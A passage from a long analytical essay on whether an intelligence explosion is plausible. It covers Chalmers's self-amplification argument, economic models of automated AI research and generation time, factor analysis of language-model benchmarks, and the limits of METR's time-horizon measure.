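Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet is that every argument of this kind would also apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain, too, is only one part of a wider system, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. A human environment has some effect on apes, but it does not turn a chimpanzee into an engineer. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, could carry out spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but the child went on learning and Kanzi did not get much further.

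*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) suggests that the advantage of the human brain over those of other apes is, early in life, mainly social. It compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who had not yet had any schooling, on the same tests. Some tests dealt with the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a tool. Others dealt with other individuals, such as copying a solution, following a gesture and working out what someone was trying to do. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time, and orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time.

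Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on everything. They think young children are distinguished by a talent for learning from others, which gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

The equal scores on the physical tasks are fairly unsurprising given that, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers deliberately chose children at an age when their physical skills are about level with a chimpanzee's. The results are still informative, since the same children were far ahead on the social tasks. But older children outperform chimpanzees on physical problems as well, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of culture from those of a maturing brain. The social tests also favoured the children in some ways. The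 testers were human, so only the apes had to read another species, and the blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) objects that the experimenters spoke to the children when they could easily have kept silent.

Even on Tomasello and Moll's reading, the capacity for culture belongs to the individual brain. A change in brains made cumulative culture possible, and culture then grew with little further change in brains. Whether brains or culture seems to matter more depends on who is being compared. Culture explains most of the difference between a modern engineer and a hunter of 50,000 years ago, but brains also help explain how either of them differs from a chimpanzee.

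This weakens Chollet's argument from people with very high IQs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to that argument by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They changed science enormously but never came close to ruling the world, so these examples support Chollet on power but count against him on discovery. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that even these men had ordinary human brains with small variations. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one. Only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten (0.5^10 = 1/1,024), and that person's children will usually lose the combination. Evolution can therefore build complex abilities only from parts that nearly everyone already has. This keeps the differences between people small, but it doesn't limit a machine with a different design.

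### Whether AI can have a culture

Chalmers replied to Heylighen that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in by giving the AI a robot body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain together with its surroundings. That would take more computing power, and Chalmers allows an extra century for it in his rough timetable, but his argument otherwise stays the same.

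The economist Robin Hanson criticized Chalmers from the opposite side. Culture already raises human abilities, and IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, so Hanson thought people would reach superintelligence anyway and Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years. By Hanson's own account, culture took about 100,000 years to produce a gain as large as the one from mouse to human, and Chalmers saw no reason to expect another such gain within centuries.

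A culture of machines might move faster than ours. Every human child spends decades learning what others already know, whereas a trained AI can be running in a thousand places the same day. Language models also start with much of human culture, because they learn from what people have written. In terms of Henrich's model, copies of a capable AI could have a genius's chance of making a discovery and far more than a butterfly's ten friends. But what one copy learns on the job reaches the others only if someone retrains the model or the copies leave each other notes. The copies may also share the same blind spots, and if they all have the same ideas, their culture will have little to select from.

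Machines can also add to human culture instead of forming a separate one. *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, describes how Go players made better decisions after studying strategies that AlphaGo had found. Michael Muthukrishna, a researcher on cultural evolution who has often worked with Henrich, uses the case to argue that AI can find patterns in human knowledge that neither individuals nor cultures would have found.

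A culture of machines would still have to deal with human institutions. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Patel accepts that AI could become very powerful, but expects this to happen through automated firms beating human ones in ordinary competition, rather than through a single AI that outthinks everyone. One of Patel's readers objected that thousands of cooperating copies could combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people. Such a group could still fit the rule that power comes from cooperation, because the copies would be cooperating with each other.

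## The case that the argument does not need the word intelligence

Chalmers restated the singularity argument without the word "intelligence", anticipating the objection that "more intelligent" has no single meaning. He used two capacities instead. The first, G, is any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming. The second, H, is an ability that people care about, such as doing science. If G explodes and H depends on G in the right way, H will also go far beyond the human range, whether or not either counts as intelligence. Economists have since taken a similar approach, modelling how much research AI systems can do instead of how intelligent they are.

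### Chalmers's G and H

The restatement relies on two relations between quantities. G *strictly tracks* another quantity if any system with more G than another also has more of that quantity, by at least the same ratio. So a system with 10% more G must have at least 10% more of the other quantity. G *loosely tracks* a quantity if, for any level of that quantity, a large enough amount of G guarantees it. Loose tracking is much weaker, since even a tenfold rise in G might bring only a tiny improvement in the other quantity.

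Chalmers uses G′ for the highest level of G that a system can create. G is self-amplifying if our G′ is higher than our G, and if G strictly tracks G′ along the chain of systems that starts with us, in which each system creates the next. The second condition is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence.

With programming ability as G, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose human programmers score 100, and the best program they can write scores 110 as a programmer.
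2. The program has 10% more G than people have, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least 10% higher than theirs. Theirs was 110, so the program can write one that scores at least 121.
3. The second program is again at least 10% better than its maker, so it can write one that scores at least 133, and so on without end.

Unless a defeater intervenes, programming ability (G) eventually passes every level. For any level of H there is some level of G that guarantees it, so H passes every level too. For example, if a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, 73 generations that each raise G by 10% are enough.

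Chalmers's premises guarantee that H will eventually get very high, but not that it will rise suddenly, unless the generations also get much shorter. Suppose that scientific skill gains one point whenever programming ability rises tenfold. This satisfies loose tracking, because enough tenfold rises will produce any score. But if programming ability grows 10% per generation, each point takes about 24 generations, so scientific skill climbs steadily while programming ability grows exponentially.

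The conditions for G can be relaxed. Strict tracking has to hold only within some type of system we can build, and only for as many generations as the explosion needs. G can also work indirectly. For example, better programmers may be no happier than worse ones, but they may be better at creating happy systems. A machine far below people in most respects could start the process if it could improve its own G. This is a good reply to pluralists such as Kelly and LeCun, who deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale but can still accept that one program may be better at programming than another.

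However, "10% more programming ability" requires a ratio scale, just as "10% more intelligent" does, and strict tracking can fail if the measure is rescaled.

When Chalmers presented the argument in New York, a philosopher in the audience complained that G was an unspecified quantity, connected by an unspecified function to a set of unspecified abilities. That is a fair complaint about the general version, because an argument that works for any G with the right properties proves nothing about the world until somebody names a G and gives evidence that it has those properties. Programming ability is at least a definite candidate, and people can test how well programs write other programs.

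### What could prevent the explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they block. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting capacity from being self-amplifying. There may be an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, people may be just short of the level needed to create something better than themselves, or returns may diminish with each generation. He finds the first possibility unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit. He also doubts that designers would get stuck at a point where every small change makes a system worse, because a designer can sometimes see a promising design that is many changes away and move directly to it, which evolution can't do.

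Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks speed could partly make up for them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists did in years. Even if it were no more intelligent than they were, it could do far more than we can.

Correlation obstacles would still let G explode, but the capacities people care about would not rise with it. Programs could become extremely good at writing programs while hardly improving at settling wars. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day version of this possibility. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so AI could keep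 getting better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy. This could happen if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. The narrow side would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress there could spill over into other work. Even a narrow explosion would therefore have large but very uneven effects.

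Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, stop systems from using abilities they have. Chalmers thinks these are the most serious obstacles, and that the most likely ones are motivational. People may decide not to build advanced AI, or the machines may have reasons not to build successors. He discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

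### The Turing example

The restatement depends on strict tracking between G and G′, and Chalmers offers only thin direct evidence for it. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. On this view, Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. A 10% gain in ability might then produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

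Thorstad objects that the example shows a small gain in ability having a large effect at only one moment in the history of computing. The proportionality thesis says that this continues through many generations of machines, and one observation can't support that. The moment is also a very favourable one, because the easy discoveries were still available in Turing's day.

His other objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. Replacing intelligence with G doesn't fix the example. If G is design ability, the computers Turing designed would need to have design ability too, and it isn't clear that they had any. It also isn't clear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, since what he designed is evidence that it was large.

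Both objections succeed against the example, but neither shows that the thesis is false. In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The closest was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who pointed out that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as a gain of at least a fixed size, which is logically correct but leaves open whether any machine can keep taking steps of that size.

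A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows the same difficulty. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because the capacity of the human brain limits both teachers and pupils. Machine design may differ, because designers can change a machine's capacity. But Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so any difference has to come from facts about machines.

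### From intelligence to research labour

A more precise account must also say how fast improvements come. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", design effort adjusted for its quality, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. (This optimization power is an amount of effort, unlike Yudkowsky's measure in bits.) If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, so that each doubling makes progress four times as fast. He argues for this assumption on the grounds that computer capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to double hardware capacity had risen about eighteenfold,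 and that a computer with twice the capacity is not twice as intelligent.

Economists avoid measuring intelligence by counting research labour. They usually start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are.
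- λ (lambda) is at most 1. Below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is above 0 and reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

With a fixed number of researchers, *A* cannot grow even exponentially, because β holds it back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automation can overcome this if the feedback loops it creates are strong enough. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the central step. Suppose AI can already do research as well as people can, and let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by efficiency:

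*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, the type of growth depends on whether the exponent 1 + λ − β is greater than 1, that is, whether λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Doubling *A* then makes progress 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as fast, so each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the exponent is 0.8. Doubling *A* makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the last and growth is slower than exponential.

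Here is how efficiency develops if it starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.5 a year:

| Years | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 (hyperbolic) | 1 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 | infinite |
| β = 0.6 (exponential) | 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 55 | 90 | 148 |
| β = 0.8 (slower than exponential) | 1 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 19 | 25 | 32 |

After two years the three rows are still close together. Telling them apart at that stage would require very good measurements, and estimates of the returns to AI research are very uncertain.

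### More researchers or better ones

Ord says this is a model of a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but none of them is any cleverer. The model gives a kind of lower limit on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that worked better. But nobody who uses the model has yet described how that would happen.

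Research labour gives the singularity argument the ratio scale that IQ lacks, but it also weakens the argument, because the model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since a thousand people who can't follow a proof don't understand it any better together.

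Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People do the remaining tasks. He shows that an explosion driven by software alone requires both to rise fast enough, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

A simple case of the model shows why efficiency is not enough. Suppose each task has its own staff, and the total time is the sum of the times for each task. AI can do 90% of the tasks, and it becomes so efficient that they take no time. The human researchers can then move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks has ten times as many people and takes a tenth of the time. Since only a tenth of the tasks are left, research as a whole goes 100 times faster. It can't go any faster than that, however many AI researchers there are. If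 AI learns to do 99% of the tasks, the limit rises to 10,000 times.

Capability alone also fails, because AI that can do more tasks still has the same computers to run on, so its labour is spread more thinly. Total research can never exceed what the people and the AI systems supply together. Efficiency gains work like population growth for AI researchers, whose number otherwise stays the same.

This model restores part of what "intelligence" was supposed to express, since it distinguishes doing more work from being able to do new kinds of work. Within a single task, however, Tadepalli still treats brilliant work as equivalent to a larger quantity of adequate work, though he thinks this is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. In his model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still explode if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough.

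Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses models of this kind to argue that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI improves.

### Ord on generation time

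The infinite value in the table depends on another assumption in Jones's equation, that progress is continuous and every tiny gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next one. Real improvements come in rounds, because researchers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. If gains feed back only once a year, efficiency after ten years in the β = 0.4 case is about 370 instead of infinite.

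Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves a theorem about it. A capability that improves in rounds becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, grow without limit.

Each round adds a finite amount, so a finite number of rounds can never add up to infinity. Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds to fit into that time, which is possible only if their lengths fall towards zero. If they do fit, even a gain of one point per round is enough.

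The rounds must also shrink quickly enough. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their total length grows without limit. The first thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. Only finitely many rounds are complete at any date, so capability remains finite even if each round multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor.

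Both conditions hold for the runaway doubling of computer speed that Yudkowsky described and that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed in 1985. Its rounds take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four rounds take as long as before, but every later round takes three months.

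| Doublings completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with the start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 512 |
| Years taken, no minimum | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 3.94 | 3.99 |
| Years taken, minimum of three months | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |

At year 4, when speed would have been infinite, it is only 32 times its starting value. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or rising sixteenfold every year.

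With a minimum generation time, growth becomes exponential if each round multiplies speed by the same factor, as in the example. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If each round multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. Ord thinks this last case is the more realistic kind of explosion, but the models economists normally use exclude it, because in them all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

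He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI development take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software it uses to organise its own work. Others take months, such as training a new model, or decades, such as replacing the machines that print computer chips. The very fast loops affect only a small part of the whole, and would probably run out of useful improvements if nothing else changed.

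Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at a speed set by machines. It would finally level off as the technology approached some limit.

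An explosion could still be fast. Even with the three-month minimum, computers would be a million times faster than at the start in less than eight years. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year.

He suggests that AI companies could be required to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so a fall from twelve months to six has a clear meaning whatever intelligence is. But a falling generation time could not show that a singularity was coming, because the theorem depends on the whole series of generations, and the times might shrink for years and then reach a minimum.

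## Whether machine abilities can be measured on one scale

Measuring how much better each new AI system is than the last requires a scale of ability, whereas measuring generation time requires only a calendar. A single scale is useful only if the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together closely enough for one number to represent them. Equal distances on the scale must also represent equal improvements, or nobody can tell whether progress is steady or accelerating.

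### One large factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can apply factor analysis to language models much as psychologists apply it to people. The models take the place of Spearman's schoolboys, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, replace school subjects. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting the next word of a text. But it covered only 29 models, very few for this method. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor in a much larger sample. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), they described this factor as achievement rather than intelligence because they saw little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

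Newer studies mostly find one large factor too. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) is an exception. It covers more tasks and splits broad abilities such as language understanding into several narrower ones.

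| | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of the variance |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Several factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of the variance |

The first factor in human test scores usually explains less than half of the variance, so AI benchmarks seem to have more in common than human tests do. The percentages are only roughly comparable, partly because using fewer tests raises the share. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, the leading component accounts for 76% of the variance in five tests but 71% in 40.

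The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this as a reason for the conflicting results. Psychologists spent decades working out which tests cover human intelligence, and AI may need different ones, just as children need different tests from adults. Researchers can also describe the same data as having one factor or three. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but two more are larger than random data would produce.

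Abilities may also be more closely correlated in some areas than in others. *DEPART* (2026) compares models on two groups of benchmarks. On tests of language understanding, overall differences between models accounted for 67% of the variance in scores. On tests of reasoning, a model's overall level typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points, but its score on a particular benchmark typically differed by 12 points from what its overall level would suggest. A single number would therefore summarize a model's language understanding fairly well but would be a poor guide to which reasoning problems it can solve.

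### Why age and size make abilities correlate

Suppose a school gives a spelling test and a long-jump test to all its pupils, aged six to twelve. The older children will do better at both. If age accounts for 64% of the variance in each test and nothing else connects them, the scores will correlate at 0.64. The general factor found by factor analysis would be age.

Language models have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It warns that such correlations depend heavily on the range of models included. Some benchmarks have scores for models ranging from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to 2025's Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test.

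Krakauer tried to remove the effect of the models' age. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. If the benchmarks had nothing else in common, these distances would have been uncorrelated. But all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first factor explained 77% of the remaining variance.

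Size probably accounts for part of what remains, because a company may release small and large versions of a model on the same day. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns used a statistical model that treated size separately, the dominant factor split into narrower abilities.

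Whether the models' age and size spoil the result depends on the question. A psychologist who asks whether a bright ten-year-old is bright at everything has to compare ten-year-olds with each other. The singularity argument is more like a claim about how children's abilities grow as they get older. If making a model larger improves all its abilities, then a machine that can build larger models can improve them all too. Defenders of Alexander's comparison with strength predicted that size would have this effect, so they treat it as part of the result rather than a confound. The effect of release date is weaker evidence, since two abilities can improve in the same year for unrelated reasons.

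### Whether the general factor is weakening

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a fall in the share of variance that the first factor explains. The share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first took the same approach, building ever larger models with more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as programming, tool use and long chains of reasoning. The share was 64% for four later models, on a smaller set of benchmarks.

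The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only seven models, one unusual model can change the result. The first period was also twice as long as the second, so its models differed more in age, which would raise the correlations. Between the two periods, the average score rose from 59% to 80%. When most models score near the top of a test, their scores vary less and the correlations shrink, much as ability scores predict performance less well among people an employer has already selected. Krakauer also found no statistically reliable second factor in either period.

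He also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs. After he removed it from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He infers that models improve in some areas at the expense of others. But removing the factor would produce nearly the same average without any trade-off. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, this forces the correlations to average −0.25.

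Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. These pairs are more informative because they suggest something like Carroll's hierarchy, with narrower abilities beneath a general factor.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything they do. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

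The first component in Epoch AI's data explains about half of the variance. The second, which has borderline statistical significance, is associated with being good at using computers to carry out tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, though that training might also help with other tasks.

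A better test would be to find an unusual task that nobody had trained the models on, and see whether the models that are better in general are also better at it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task was left out.

The difference matters for an intelligence explosion. In a deep world, an AI that improves its successor's programming ability also makes it a better scientist and negotiator. In a contingent world, each of these abilities requires separate work, and the AI may lack the data to do it. Progress could still be broad and fast, since an AI company can work on hundreds of abilities at once, but improving one would not improve the others.

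### Strong models with odd weaknesses

Even a very strong general factor leaves room for surprising weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model looks for tokens hidden in a set of boxes and must avoid reopening boxes needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, but 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. People who could see their past moves averaged 0.98 overall.

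Some models were also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.41 on an easy picture version of the box test, and its score varied widely over three identical runs. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did. Some of the others did relatively better on the versions people found hard.

Newer models may have closed these gaps, but the gaps show that a system near the top of the general benchmarks could fail at an easy task.

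Such gaps are compatible with a factor that explains 75% of the variance. A weakness that all models share does not affect the factor, just as an ability that all people share does not affect human *g*.

### When the same progress is linear and exponential

Suppose that AI abilities rose together perfectly. A single ranking would then put all systems in order, but it would not show how fast they were improving. Ord explains the problem with Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and Go by their results against each other. Only the difference between two ratings matters. Ignoring draws, the stronger player's odds of winning are

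odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

An advantage of 100 points gives odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1. An advantage of 200 points gives 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1. So if a program gains 100 points a year, its odds against an opponent who never improves grow by a factor of 1.78 every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
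| Odds against a player rated 2,000 | 1 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 5.62 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 99% |

All three rows describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning rises more and more slowly. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is really linear or exponential, and that measures of overall AI progress have the same problem.

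This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments against the singularity. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in all five had improved only linearly while computing power had grown exponentially. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But the review used Elo ratings for chess and Go, and the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. Odds are one such measure, though there is no more reason to treat them as the correct measure of intelligence than Elo ratings.

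Thorstad's other example illustrates the opposite error, which is to assume that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so on this assumption computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad says anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligent" means, and why a machine with so much more intelligence should be that much better at designing machines. The number of transistors doubled about 25 times over the period, or once every two years, so a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, would show steady linear progress instead.

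Chalmers conceded that his argument would fail on some rescaled measures. A logarithmic scale is one example. Suppose three successive machines score 100, 110 and 121. Each scores 10% higher than the one before, as the proportionality thesis requires. The logarithms of their scores are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, which are gains of 2.07% and then 2.03%. These gains will keep shrinking, so the thesis is false on this scale even though the machines are the same.

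### What survives a change of scale

Ord shows that many changes of scale do not affect whether a singularity occurs in the strict mathematical sense. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Odds and Elo ratings are similar in this sense, so if a program's odds passed every finite level before a certain date, its rating would also pass every finite level before that date.

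Weaker claims about acceleration do depend on the choice of scale. A quantity that goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is only exponential growth.

Ord's result has limited practical use, because nobody can observe growth without limit. Every record of test scores ends at a finite number, and a change of scale can turn any rising finite series into a straight line. Without choosing a scale, observers can still check how the systems rank and when each passed particular tests.

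The result also fails for measures with a ceiling, as with the chess programs in Hutter's example. When a machine stops failing, its average time between failures, a common engineering measure, becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord compares this with a "coordinate singularity" in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Decades later physicists established that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates and would disappear with better ones.

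Real runaway growth in one quantity could also happen without matching growth in other abilities, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Ord gives the example of computing efficiency, since even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks where no program can score the answers.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software engineering, that would take human experts anything from seconds to many hours. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results for a series of well-known models:

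| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 hours | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every five months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year.

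Working time has a true zero and equal units, so these growth rates are meaningful. But they describe the length of tasks, and a ten-hour task need not be ten times as hard as a one-hour task. It might be ten one-hour tasks in a row, in which case a longer horizon could just mean fewer mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each hour's worth of work, it will succeed half the time at tasks of 6.6 hours. If the risk falls to 5%, the horizon rises to 13.5 hours, although the model may not have learned to do anything new. Ord therefore likens the horizon to the time between failures, and an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on this kind of task rather than infinite intelligence.

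The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that horizons are much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. In the example with a 10% risk per hour, the horizon drops from 6.6 hours at 50% success to 2.1 hours at 80%, and to less than six minutes at 99%. Marcus is right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an engineer for 12 hours. But halving the hourly risk of failure roughly doubles all these horizons, so a low bar does not by itself make the growth rate misleading.

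A more serious problem is that METR's test has become too easy for the latest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now uses a second version with more tasks, but METR (2026) acknowledged when it introduced this version that few of the tasks were too hard for those models. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the estimate for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, so the data hardly showed whether the new model was slightly or vastly better. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human time for many of the long tasks is a guess.

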